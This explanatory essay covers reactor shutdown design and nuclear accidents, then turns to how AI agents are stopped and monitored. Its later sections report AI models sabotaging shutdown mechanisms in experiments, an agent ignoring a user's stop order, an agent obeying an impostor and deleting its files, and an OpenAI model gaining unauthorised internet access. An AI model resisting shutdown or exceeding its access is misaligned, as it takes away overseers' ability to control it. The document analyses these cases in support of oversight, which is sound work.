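The American rules are in the Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, which became Appendix A to the reactor licensing regulations in 1971. Criterion 28 requires designers to limit how much and how fast reactivity, a measure of how far k is above or below 1, can increase. They must consider accidents such as a control rod shooting or dropping out of the core, a broken steam pipe, or a sudden inflow of cold water. None of these may cause more than slight local damage to the vessel and pipes that hold the coolant, or seriously interfere with cooling the core. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later took over reactor licensing, and its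 *Nuclear Design* describes how reviewers check designs against this standard.

Suppose a fault starts pulling rods out of a critical reactor and raises k by 0.0002 every second. If nothing else affects k, the reactor becomes prompt critical in about 32 seconds. A protection system that needs five seconds to detect the fault and shut the reactor down will stop it when k is about 1.001. If the rods come out ten times as fast, the reactor becomes prompt critical in just over three seconds, and the same protection system acts too late. The rate limit therefore sets the length of the intervention window, which the previous section compared with response time.

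Reactor control rods are withdrawn slowly, which limits how fast power can rise, but they can be inserted quickly to shut the reactor down. In a typical large pressurized-water reactor, the common type in which water under high pressure cools the core, motors raise the rods at no more than a little over a meter a minute, so withdrawing one completely takes more than three minutes. In an emergency shutdown, or scram, the system cuts the current to the magnetic grips that hold the rods, and gravity drops them into the core in two or three seconds. A power failure also releases the rods.

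The criteria were still in force in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Appendix A to Part 50*. Developers can also use a newer framework, Part 53. For those who do, eCFR's *§ 53.440 Design requirements* requires analysis, testing or operating experience showing that each safety feature meets functional criteria.

### Feedback and automatic protection

The core itself can provide some of the protection, without a sensor, a power supply or an operator. Criterion 11 in *10 CFR 50 App A* requires designers to choose a core in which the immediate physical effects of a rapid rise in reactivity tend to counteract it. In most water-cooled reactors, two effects do this. As the fuel heats up, it almost immediately absorbs more neutrons without splitting. Hotter water expands or boils, leaving less of it to slow the neutrons down, and fast neutrons are less likely to split uranium-235.

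This feedback can be strong enough to end a burst of power without the rods. General Electric compared SL-1 with experiments on the SPERT and BORAX test reactors, where operators had deliberately caused short bursts of power, many of which did not destroy the core. But criterion 11 applies only to a plant's normal operating power range, and feedback that works well in that range may be weaker or even reversed outside it.

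Other faults need a scram, and criterion 20 requires a protection system that starts automatically. Criterion 25 requires this system to protect the fuel against any single fault in the equipment that controls reactivity, such as the accidental withdrawal of rods. Operators can also press the scram button, but the plant's safety must not depend on how quickly they do so. Designers commonly assume that operators do nothing useful in the first 30 minutes of an accident. This assumption is similar to the allowance for alarms in chemical plants, but reactor designers use it to decide what the machinery must handle alone.

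Automation still leaves the problem of passing control between the machine and a person. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, describe automated safety functions as standard in nuclear plants, with people as the fallback. They consider a bad handover a major hazard, because a person may take control too late, without understanding the plant's state, or without completing the handover. Their example is a 2010 incident at the Arkansas Nuclear One plant, where a control rod was not properly switched from automatic to manual control and the reactor's power rose too high within about 40 seconds.

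### SL-1

On the evening of January 3, 1961, three military operators were reassembling the mechanism that moved the central control rod of SL-1, a reactor at a federal test station in Idaho. The reactor was already shut down, and the job required lifting the rod a few inches by hand to remove a clamp. One of them lifted it about 20 inches, and the resulting explosion killed all three men.

General Electric's investigators reconstructed the accident from the wreckage, where they found the rod stuck at 20 inches. They estimated that the reactor had become critical at 16.7 inches and prompt critical at 17.6. They then built a mock-up and timed several people pulling the rod. A subject pulling as hard as possible took about 50 milliseconds to move it from 16.7 to 20 inches, and a casual pull took 75. At the average speed of the casual pull, the rod would have moved the 0.9 inches from critical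 to prompt critical in about 20 milliseconds.

Power then grew by a factor of e (about 2.7) roughly every four milliseconds and peaked at about 19,000 megawatts, in a reactor built to produce three megawatts. At that rate, power takes about 70 milliseconds to reach the peak from 400 watts, the starting level in the investigators' simulations. The investigators noted that the person holding the rod would not have had time to respond to the surge.

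A scram could not have helped either, because the other four control rods were already in the core and the only one left to insert was in the operator's hands.

Physical feedback ended the surge, but too late to save the reactor. As the fuel heated the water, steam pushed water out of the core and the reaction stopped. However, the investigators estimated that steam began to form about three milliseconds after the surface of the fuel plates reached boiling temperature. SL-1's power roughly doubled in that time. By the time the power peaked, the centers of the hottest fuel plates were beginning to vaporize.

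The reaction released 130 megawatt-seconds of energy, or about 36 kilowatt-hours, slightly more than the electricity an average American home uses in a day. The release was so fast that steam threw a seven-foot column of water against the lid of the vessel at about 160 feet per second. The impact produced pressures of around 10,000 pounds per square inch and lifted the vessel about nine feet. The accident lasted between two and four seconds, from the first movement of the rod until the vessel fell back into place. Explaining it took nearly two years, according to Idaho National Laboratory.

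The investigators ruled out a chemical explosion as the cause but did not try to explain why someone had pulled the rod so far. They could not tell whether the person had meant to pull it out completely, because several kinds of movement fit the evidence, including a quick tug that the person then tried to stop.

SL-1 lacked both of the limits that criterion 28 later required. What is Nuclear's *The SL-1 disaster* lists two lessons: later drive mechanisms prevent anyone from removing a rod quickly, and withdrawing a single rod should never be enough to make a shutdown reactor critical. The second lesson matters even when the first is in place, because a motor moving SL-1's rod at the speed of a modern drive, about 45 inches a minute, would still have taken the reactor from critical to prompt critical in 1.2 seconds. This is 60 times longer than it would have taken with the casual pull, but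 shorter than a typical scram.

### Chernobyl

At Chernobyl in 1986, the reactor could speed up faster than its operators could stop it. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, revised an earlier account that had blamed the operators almost entirely. It includes a Soviet commission's report with a second-by-second log.

Reactors of this type, called RBMKs, used graphite to slow the neutrons and water to cool the fuel. Because the graphite did most of the slowing, the water mainly affected the reaction by absorbing neutrons. When water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer of them and the power tended to rise, which produced more steam. At normal power other effects outweighed this one and kept the overall feedback negative, but at low power, with most of the control rods withdrawn, the overall feedback became positive.

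The emergency shutdown was also slow. The rods took 18 seconds to enter the core completely because they had to push through water in narrow channels. In 1986, Soviet experts told an international meeting that the large number of rods made up for their slow movement. The commission was right to reject this argument, because adding more rods does not make the first few seconds any safer if all the rods take several seconds to have an effect.

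The rods could even strengthen the reaction at first. Each had a length of graphite attached below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water below it. As the rod began to descend, the graphite pushed out this water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity rose in the lower part of the core before the absorbing part of the rod could reduce it.

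The size of this effect depended on how many rods were already partly inserted, which operators measured as an equivalent number of rods called the operating reactivity margin. Calculations after the accident showed that with a margin of about 30 rods, a scram reduced reactivity strongly. With 15, the official minimum, a scram had only a modest effect in the first six seconds. With seven, it increased reactivity for the first eight seconds.

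On the night of April 26, the operators were testing whether a turbine could briefly keep the cooling pumps running as it slowed down. They had planned to start at 700 megawatts of heat or more, but they could not get the reactor above 200 and went ahead anyway. Investigators later calculated that the margin was about eight rods shortly before the test began. The operators probably did not know this, because the computer that calculated it was 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes per cycle, and no alarm sounded if the margin fell too low. They also thought of the margin mainly as a way to keep the power evenly spread through the core, and did not know that it affected the emergency shutdown.

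The commission's log gives the final sequence:

- At 1:23:04 a.m., the test began. Four of the eight main pumps started to slow down, which reduced the flow of water through the core.
- At 1:23:40, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the rods began to move.
- At 1:23:43, alarms signaled that the power was rising too fast and had passed 530 megawatts.
- At 1:23:49, a signal indicated high pressure around the core, a sign that at least one fuel channel had burst. The rod drives also lost power.

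The rods stopped before they were fully inserted. The burst signal came nine seconds after the operator pressed the button, and full insertion would have taken twice that long.

Nobody knows for certain what started the surge, and the IAEA's advisers said the truth might never be known. Slower pumps would have meant more steam, which the advisers thought probably added some reactivity before the rods added more. They judged the rods' contribution "probably a decisive contributory factor". Other events, including the failure of a pump or a fuel channel, could have caused a similar accident in this reactor. The advisers concluded that relying on operators to act quickly to prevent such a surge was in "unacceptable conflict" with the principle of automatic protection. An automatic scram that used the same rods in the same positions might not have saved the reactor, because it would have started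 with the same rise in reactivity.

This was partly because the same rods served several purposes. Operators moved them to adjust the power and keep it evenly distributed, but the rods' positions also determined how the core responded to steam and how well a scram would work. When the operators withdrew rods to keep the power up, they also weakened the emergency shutdown. A shutdown system that operators do not use for routine control avoids this conflict, though separate systems can still fail together.

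Engineers had discovered the rods' effect in late 1983, during the startup of a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and of the Chernobyl reactor itself. The chief designer told other plants about the problem and promised changes, but had made none by the time of the accident. According to the IAEA's advisers, many people believed that the conditions under which the effect mattered would never occur.

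After the accident, Soviet engineers worked to slow the growth of power and speed up shutdown. They added fixed absorbers and changed the fuel so that steam increased the power less. They replaced the control rods with a design that left no column of water underneath, and cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12. They also installed 24 fast-acting rods, which could in less than 2.5 seconds reduce reactivity enough to offset a complete loss of cooling water. On the night of the accident, the first alarms for rising power came three seconds after the operator pressed the shutdown button.

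## Redundant shutdown and why backups fail together

A fast scram is useful only if it works when needed. Any sensor, switch or valve can break, so reactor designers install more of each than the job requires. This redundancy protects well against faults that affect one part at a time, but much less well against common-cause failures, in which a single cause disables several safeguards that were supposed to be separate. Such failures interfered with shutdowns at two American plants, Browns Ferry in 1980 and Salem in 1983.

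### From sensor to shutdown

In a reactor's protection system, sensors measure quantities such as power, coolant pressure and the water level in the steam generators. Designers often install four separately wired sensors for each important quantity. When a sensor's reading passes a set limit, its channel sends a signal that counts as a vote to shut down. In a two-out-of-four system, any two votes start a scram.

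Requiring two votes is a compromise between missed faults and false alarms. Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 100 chance of missing a real fault and a 1 in 100 chance of raising a false alarm in a given month, and that the sensors fail independently:

| Arrangement | Chance of missing a real fault | Chance of a false scram in a month |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Either of two | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 50 |
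| Both of two | about 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any two of four | about 1 in 250,000 | about 1 in 1,700 |

With four sensors, technicians can also take one out of service for testing, and the other three can still tolerate a failure.

The shutdown signal then goes to the trip breakers, which are large electrical switches. Each reactor at Salem, in New Jersey, had two of them in series on the line that powered the control rods' magnetic grips, so opening either one would drop the rods.

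If the control rods do not go in, operators need another way to stop the reaction. Criterion 26 of the American General Design Criteria requires two independent systems for controlling reactivity, based on different principles. One must use control rods. The other usually adds boron to the cooling water, where it absorbs neutrons whatever the rods' position. Pumping in enough boron takes minutes, while rods drop in seconds. The criterion allows this because the second system only has to keep up with planned, normal changes in power.

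### What each safeguard guards against

Criteria 20 to 29 cover protection and the control of reactivity. Three of them, on automatic shutdown (20), rod malfunctions (25) and limits on adding reactivity (28), have already come up. Most of the others deal with ways in which the protection system itself could fail:

| Safeguard | What it guards against | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | One part breaks or is out for testing | 21 |
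| Testing during operation | A part has broken without anyone knowing | 21 |
| Independence | A fire, a flood or a maintenance error affects several channels | 22 |
| Diversity | Every copy of a part has the same flaw | 22 and 26 |
| Fail-safe design | The system loses power or compressed air, or someone disconnects it | 23 |
| Separation from ordinary control | One fault both upsets the reactor and disables its protection | 24 |

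Criterion 27 requires that the reactivity control systems together keep the core coolable in an accident, even if some control rods stick. Criterion 29 requires an extremely high probability that the protection systems will work during the upsets engineers expect in a plant's lifetime.

Separation is the least obvious of these safeguards. Suppose a reactor's control and protection systems share one sensor for the water level in a steam generator, and the sensor sticks at a high reading. The control system reduces the flow of water and the real level falls, but the protection system does not respond because it receives the same false reading. With separate sensors, the control system would make the same mistake, but the protection system would detect the falling level and shut the reactor down. Chernobyl's operators faced a related problem because they used the same rods for routine control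 and emergency shutdown.

The criteria are stricter about single failures than about shared ones. Criterion 21 requires that no single failure disable protection, while criterion 22 requires diversity only "to the extent practical." The introduction lists the possibility of "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters not yet worked out. That passage was still in the August 2026 text reproduced by CustomsMobile, 55 years after the criteria took effect.

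### The beta-factor model

Engineers often estimate the effect of shared causes with the beta-factor model. It divides a part's failures into two groups. A fraction β comes from causes that disable all the redundant parts at once, and the rest are independent. If each of two channels fails with probability p when needed, the probability that both fail is roughly

P ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures were independent, both channels would fail together once in a million demands. If a tenth of the failures are shared, shared failures disable both channels in 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000, demands. Independent failures coincide in less than 1 in a million, so they hardly matter. The pair therefore fails about 100 times as often as it would if all failures were independent.

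Adding a third identical channel barely helps. If failures were independent, it would reduce the probability of losing every channel from one in a million to one in a billion. In the beta-factor model, that probability stays at about one in 10,000, because the shared causes disable the third channel too. Halving β, perhaps by buying the second channel from another manufacturer, would help more, because it would roughly halve the probability of losing both channels.

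The model overestimates the risk of failure in large groups, because a shared cause may disable only two parts out of four. American analysts mostly use a refinement, the alpha-factor model, which accounts for how many parts fail in each event. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest estimates from the database that Idaho National Laboratory keeps for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

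For a pair of motor-driven pumps that should start on demand, about 1.1 percent of failure events involve both pumps. In 1,000 failure events, each pump would fail about 505 times, and 11 of those failures would be shared, so β is about 2 percent. With that value, the two channels in the example would fail together about once in 48,000 demands. This is better than 1 in 10,000, but still about 20 times as often as if the channels failed independently.

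The cause of a failure also affects how likely it is to be shared. Both pumps fail in about 3.5 percent of events caused by their environment, such as heat or debris, compared with 1.9 percent of those caused by human error and 1.5 percent of those caused by design. The environmental figure is higher because two pumps in the same room are exposed to the same dust.

Common-cause failures have become much rarer. The database records 164 in American plants in the five years from 1997 to 2001, including 25 complete ones, in which the whole group failed. In the four years from 2017 to 2020, it records 13, including two complete ones. Ma and colleagues point out that this makes future estimates harder, because analysts have fewer failures to base them on.

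### Browns Ferry 3

Browns Ferry 3 is a boiling-water reactor in Alabama. Its control rods enter the core from below, so gravity can't insert them, and high-pressure water pushes each one up instead. The reactor had 185 rods, each with its own drive, valves and tank of pressurized water, which looks like an extreme case of redundancy.

But every drive also had to push out about three-quarters of a gallon of water as its rod moved in. The drives on the east side of the core emptied into one set of pipes and those on the west side into another. These pipes, called the scram discharge volume, had room for about 3.3 gallons per drive, but only if they were empty when the scram began.

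On June 28, 1980, operators shutting the reactor down for maintenance started a routine manual scram at about 35 percent power (NRC documents give figures from 30 to 36 percent). The rods on the west side went in properly, but according to the NRC's *Bulletin 80-17* (1980), 76 on the east side did not go in fully. The operators let some water drain from the pipes and tried again, which left 59 rods partly out, and a third attempt left 47. After a longer drain, a fourth scram inserted them all. This took about 15 minutes, compared with less than three seconds for a normal scram, but the core's cooling remained normal throughout.

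The failure pattern suggested that the problem was in the east-side pipes. The NRC's *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3* (Lanik, 1981) estimated that these pipes had only about 40 gallons of free space at the first attempt. Roughly 90 drives, each expelling three-quarters of a gallon, would have needed almost 70 gallons, even without leaks. The nearly full pipes also explain why water took only 19 seconds to reach the high-level switches in a tank farther along, compared with 42 to 54 seconds in earlier scrams.

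The designers had anticipated that the pipes might fill. Four float switches in that tank were supposed to scram the reactor automatically while there was still room for the water. But the tank was on the west side, and the east-side pipes drained into it through about 150 feet of two-inch pipe that dropped only 19 inches. Water could leave the tank faster than it flowed in, so the tank could stay nearly empty while the east-side pipes filled. Having four switches protected against one of them breaking, but because all four were in the tank, none could detect water backing up in the east-side pipes.

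Lanik found that a single blockage on the west side could have filled both sets of pipes and disabled all 185 rods. Investigators never established why water had collected on the east side, but they thought the most likely cause was a blocked drain or vent. The drains ran into a waste-water system that the plant did not treat as safety equipment, even though a fault there could disable a safety function.

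While investigating, the NRC found a problem with the fail-safe design. Compressed air held the scram valves shut, so a complete loss of air would open them and insert the rods. But a partial loss might open them only slightly, and water could then leak past the drives and fill the discharge pipes without moving the rods. If each drive leaked two gallons a minute, 370 gallons a minute would enter pipes that held about 600 gallons. Operators would have only a minute or two to start a scram before they lost the ability. The NRC ordered plants to install a device that scrams the reactor automatically when air pressure falls too low.

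Plants also had to connect the pipes to their level sensors so that the sensors would give a warning in time. Lanik recommended putting the tank directly under the pipes and using more than one kind of sensor. The NRC's analysts called for emergency procedures for a partial scram, which Browns Ferry had lacked.

### Salem

At Salem, the shared fault was in the trip breakers. Each breaker had two devices that could open it. The undervoltage device opened the breaker when its electrical supply was cut, so a power failure would also cause a scram. The shunt device needed electricity to open the breaker. An automatic scram used only the undervoltage device, while the manual switch used both.

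The first warnings came from Salem's second reactor, where a breaker failed a test in August 1982. The NRC's *LER No. 311/83-001 and 311/82-072* reports that on January 6, 1983, one breaker failed to open during a real scram at 46 percent power, but the other opened and the rods dropped. Redundancy had worked, but the failure showed that the other breaker might have the same problem.

On February 22, while Salem 1 was starting up at 20 percent power, the water level in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system signaled a scram, but neither breaker opened. An operator who saw the water levels falling used the manual switch about three seconds later, and the rods dropped. The plant's staff looked into the manual shutdown but did not realize that the automatic one had failed.

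They restarted the reactor with the same breakers. On February 25, at 12 percent power, both breakers again failed to open automatically, and 25 seconds passed before operators shut the reactor down by hand. Dircks (1983) told the NRC's commissioners in *Salem Restart Status Report* that the company discovered the first failure only on February 26, when it examined the computer record more closely after the NRC had asked questions.

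The undervoltage devices had jammed. Wear, dirt and poor lubrication had all probably contributed, and the NRC staff considered wear from frequent use the most likely main cause. The plant had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them. In January, after the failure at Salem 2, workers cleaned and lubricated the devices on Salem 1, but they did so under work orders marked as unrelated to safety and did not follow the manufacturer's latest advice. The staff listed corrosion from improper lubrication that month as another possible contributor, so maintenance prompted by one breaker's failure may have helped cause others to fail.

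Regular testing did not prevent the failure either. The plant tested each breaker's undervoltage device every two months and operated its shunt device weekly. These tests did not reveal the developing fault, and repeated use may have worsened the wear. Both breakers had also opened properly during scrams on February 20, two days before they failed.

The electrical design was fail-safe in that cutting the power was supposed to open the breakers, but cutting the power could not overcome friction in a stuck latch. Each breaker already had a different kind of device that could have opened it, but the designers had not connected that device to the automatic signal.

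The operators acted in time. In the worst case Dircks describes, a complete loss of the water supply to the steam generators, pressure would stay within design limits if someone shut off the turbine within about 90 seconds, even with the reactor still running. Even so, a later NRC analysis, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, put the probability of core damage at 0.23 percent for each event. It assumed a one in ten chance that operators would fail to shut the reactor down by hand.

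### The 1984 rule

In July 1983, the NRC sent every reactor operator a list of required actions. According to the NRC's *Issue 75*, plants with designs like Salem's had to connect the automatic signal to the shunt device as well. All plants had to test their different shutdown devices independently and find the cause of any unscheduled shutdown before restarting.

The NRC was already working on a broader rule. Engineers call an ordinary upset followed by a failed automatic shutdown an "anticipated transient without scram," and regulators and the nuclear industry had argued about its likelihood since the early 1970s. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* reports estimates of the failure rate of existing designs that ranged from below one in a million reactor-years to as high as one in 1,000. Nobody could settle this by waiting for failures, and a calculation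 that left out shared causes would tend toward the lower figure.

The NRC adopted the rule in June 1984. It required pressurized-water reactors to have equipment, separate from the normal scram system, that would shut off the turbine and start a backup water supply to the steam generators if a scram failed. Reactors made by Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox also had to have a second scram system of a different design. Westinghouse plants such as Salem did not need a second scram system, but they had to make the change to the shunt devices.

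Boiling-water reactors needed a separate way to trigger insertion of the rods, a boron injection system of a specified capacity, and automatic shutoff of the pumps that circulate water through the core. Less circulation leaves more steam in the core, which lowers the power. The second trigger would help if the first failed, but it uses the same drives and discharge pipes. If those pipes were full, as at Browns Ferry, neither trigger would insert the rods, and the operators would have to rely on boron.

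### Fukushima and decay heat

At Browns Ferry and Salem, inserting the rods ended the emergency because the cooling systems were working. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake caused automatic scrams at the three reactors then running at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The rods stopped the chain reactions, but all three cores later melted.

After a scram, the radioactive fragments left by fission keep decaying and producing heat. This heat is about 6.5 percent of the reactor's full power just after shutdown, 1.5 percent an hour later and 0.4 percent after a day. Fukushima's first reactor produced about 1,380 megawatts of heat at full power. An hour after the scram it was still producing about 20 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 30 tonnes of water an hour at atmospheric pressure. If nobody replaces the water, the fuel eventually overheats and melts.

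The scram halted the reactors but did not leave them in a safe state, because cooling them still required electricity. Designers can make a reactor scram when it loses power, but its electric cooling pumps will stop.

The earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and its emergency diesel generators started as designed. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site, and only one of the 13 emergency generators continued to supply power. It was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood in a separate building on higher ground, and workers used it to keep the plant's fifth and sixth reactors safe. Two other air-cooled generators survived the flood, but having a different type of generator was not enough, because the water ruined the electrical equipment that connected them to the reactors.

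The first reactor also had a cooling system that could work without pumps. Its designers made the valves close if the leak-detection circuit lost power, so that a broken pipe could not drain the reactor. Japanese government investigators concluded that the flood probably triggered this protection against leaks and largely shut off cooling that the reactor needed.

### What nuclear regulators say about AI

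The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators set out joint principles for AI in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), which is not formal guidance. The paper sorts uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how independently the system acts. The most difficult uses are those with serious consequences and high autonomy, because people may not have time to check the system's output before it takes effect. The regulators say that in some applications the consequences could be so severe that using AI would be very hard to justify.

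One reason is that engineers had no method for calculating the probability that an AI component will fail, so the beta-factor calculation had no value of p to start from. The regulators also doubt that testing alone can fill the gap, because a complex system has too many possible states to test adequately. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), an earlier report prepared for the British regulator ONR, similarly found that the existing safety principles were sound but that the guidance for applying them would need further interpretation for machine learning.

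CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest getting reliability from the surrounding system instead. For example, an AI program might recommend how to move a reactor's control rods, while a simple conventional device blocks any movement faster than a fixed limit. If every movement the device allows is safe, engineers don't need to know how often the AI program is wrong, but they must show that the device is reliable and that the program cannot change the device's settings.

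A second copy of the AI program would be a poor substitute for such a device. Two identical programs that receive the same data are likely to make the same mistake, so β could be close to 1. Ma and colleagues distinguish this problem, which can affect any redundant software, from a failure in one digital system that disables equipment in several others. Ordinary hardware formulas do not account for the second problem, and analysts have to trace the connections between systems.

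A person may not be a dependable backup either. The regulators warn that operators may stop checking an AI system that is usually right, or distrust it and second-guess its correct decisions. Operators can learn the logic of a conventional protection circuit well enough to recognize when it is malfunctioning, but many AI systems provide little information about how they reach their results.

AI can affect a reactor's safety without being part of its protection system. In one of the regulators' examples, a program analyzes maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends skipping some of the work. The turbine then shuts down more often, and each shutdown can require a reactor scram. If the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands, going from one scram a year to four makes a failure in any given year about four times as likely.

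## Stopping an AI system

Researchers and lawmakers have begun to write requirements for stopping AI systems, much as regulators did for reactors. They ask for more than an off switch, partly because an agent may have started processes that continue after it is shut down.

### What a stop has to do

In a report on AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles. The eighth, interruptibility, is that people must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent must have no way to tamper with the controls. The report is a companion to the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety that followed a meeting Singapore organized in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

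Pausing, redirecting, stopping and reversing are four separate abilities. Suppose an agent is merging duplicate records in a hospital's database and starts merging the records of different patients who share a name. Pausing the agent keeps its place in the list, so it can continue if the alarm was false. Redirecting gives it a corrected rule and keeps the correct merges. Stopping ends the job, and reversing separates the patients' records again. Bengio and colleagues assign reversal to whoever controls the environment the agent runs in, which may be the company using it, the cloud provider or both. In the PocketOS case, that was Railway, which held the off-site backups.

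The controls also have to work from outside the agent's reasoning loop. In an agent built on a language model, a program sends the model text, the model replies with a command, and the program runs the command and sends back the result. An order typed to the agent reaches the model as more text, which the model may or may not follow. This is how a Cursor agent could run more commands after its user told it to run nothing. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a more reliable method. The model's reply has no effect until ordinary software carries it out, so an operator can revoke the software's passwords, close its accounts or cut its connection, whatever the model writes.

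Experiments support this design. In a study that Perez cites, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish their task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most models became more likely to resist when the researchers moved that instruction into the system prompt, which should take priority over anything a user types.

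An agent can also obey the wrong person. In another case that Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and told an agent to shut down. The agent complied, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. A stop command therefore needs an identity check, but the check must be quick enough for the real owner to stop the agent in an emergency.

Bengio and colleagues recommend a range of responses, from slowing the agent down or pausing it to cutting off its access to sensitive resources or shutting it down completely. The drawback is that someone has to choose between them under pressure. Pausing is usually a good first choice because an operator can resume the agent if the pause was a mistake.

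### A halt "in a safe state"

The European Union's AI Act contains a similar requirement. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to bring it to a halt "in a safe state" through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure." High-risk systems include those used as safety components of certain regulated products and those used for purposes listed in the Act, such as deciding who gets into a school. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that lawmakers have delayed the high-risk obligations until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

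Stopping a system "in a safe state" requires much more than halting it. For example, an agent moving 10,000 customer accounts to a new database might delete each old account before writing the new one, in which case a halt between those steps would lose a customer's account. If the agent instead copies all the accounts, checks them and only then deletes the old ones, an operator can halt it at any moment without losing anything. Because the order of the steps determines whether a halt is safe, the designer has to consider stopping when planning the work.

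Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that an AI system can always be stopped and returned to a safe state. They argue that a kill switch triggered by particular events requires designers to foresee those events, which is difficult when an agent works in unfamiliar situations. An agent that has taken irreversible actions may also have left no safe state to return to.

The objection about foresight applies mainly to automatic switches that look for specific faults. A person can press a button for a reason nobody anticipated, and a cap on deletions or spending takes effect whatever the cause. The objection about irreversible actions is harder to answer. Designers can put a safe stopping point just before each such action, but that doesn't help an operator who notices the problem afterward.

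The Act also divides responsibility oddly. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the provider of a high-risk system must design it for oversight and specify measures for the company using it, but the Act hardly obliges that company to carry them out. Many AI agents fall outside the high-risk category, so the requirement for a stop button does not cover them.

Perez argues more broadly that stopping a system takes people and institutions as well as a switch, so the law has to say who may order a stop, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. Article 14(4)(e) leaves these matters open. Elsewhere the Act requires companies to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, but it gives no public authority the power to press the stop button. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. None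 fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system could start again.

A stop button is not enough if people don't use it, as an escalator accident shows. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Boston-area subway station, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The button was there both times, so the campaign may have helped, but one case is weak evidence.

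Perez also studied 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, classified by two language models from different companies. In 972 of them, or about 80 percent, nothing had stopped the system. A stop was available but unused in 340 of those cases. In the other 632, a stop was possible but someone would have had to create it first. Legal authority was missing in 506 of these and technology in 126.

These figures come from a database of things that went wrong, which is less likely to include stops that prevented harm. The coding rules also counted harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, which raises the share of legal gaps. The pattern was reversed for autonomous systems, where technology was missing in 30 of the 35 cases in which a stop was possible but absent. Most of those 30 involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents. Perez's legal proposals may therefore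 matter most for AI that produces content or scores people, while agents still need engineers to build the means of stopping them.

### How fast OpenAI has stopped its models

OpenAI stopped one of its research models on September 20, 2026, after the model gained limited internet access that it was not meant to have. According to OpenAI, an alert came within minutes, but the automatic stop did not trigger. People stopped the run about two and a half hours later. TechSpot covered the incident in *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026). OpenAI then kept training and evaluation of its most capable models on hold until October 1.

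The problem was detected, but the automatic command to stop the run failed. Nearly all the delay came between the alert and people stopping the run. OpenAI's staff took about 360 times as long as the slower of Salem's two manual shutdowns, which took 25 seconds. Salem's operators were already in a control room, with a dedicated shutdown switch and training in when to use it.

By November, OpenAI had a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* puts the new limit at 35 seconds from a decision to intervene until model output halts. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how the system works. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, they can raise an alert or pause the job by sending its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output,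 the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions, which may not reflect the change at once. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns. A reactor's control rods work on the same principle, dropping when the power fails. The design also has the same drawback, since a fault in one central system can interrupt every frontier research job at OpenAI. A company that suffers many of these interruptions will be tempted to build a way around the system.

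The 35 seconds start only after the decision to stop the job. If an alert takes five minutes to arrive and triggers the stop automatically, the whole response takes five minutes and 35 seconds. If the alert goes to a person who takes two hours to decide, the new system saves very little time. The improvement on September therefore depends mostly on whether the monitors will reliably send the order, and the 35-second limit is not evidence that they will.

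The agent in the earlier example, which wrongly deletes 100 records a second, would delete 900,000 records during a response of two and a half hours, but only 3,500 if the whole stop took 35 seconds. Even a 35-second stop would have saved nothing at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds, so irreversible commands need a delay as well as a fast stop.

OpenAI has also stopped models less abruptly. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to an internal model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI wrote new tests based on those failures, improved the model's training, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access. This at least partly answers the question of when a system may start again, which Perez finds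 almost every law leaves out.

### Plans that can be aborted

Control Room refuses a job's next request for model output, but this alone does not end a program the model has already started on another machine or recall an email it has sent. For these cases, operators need a way to abort the plan as well as halt the model.

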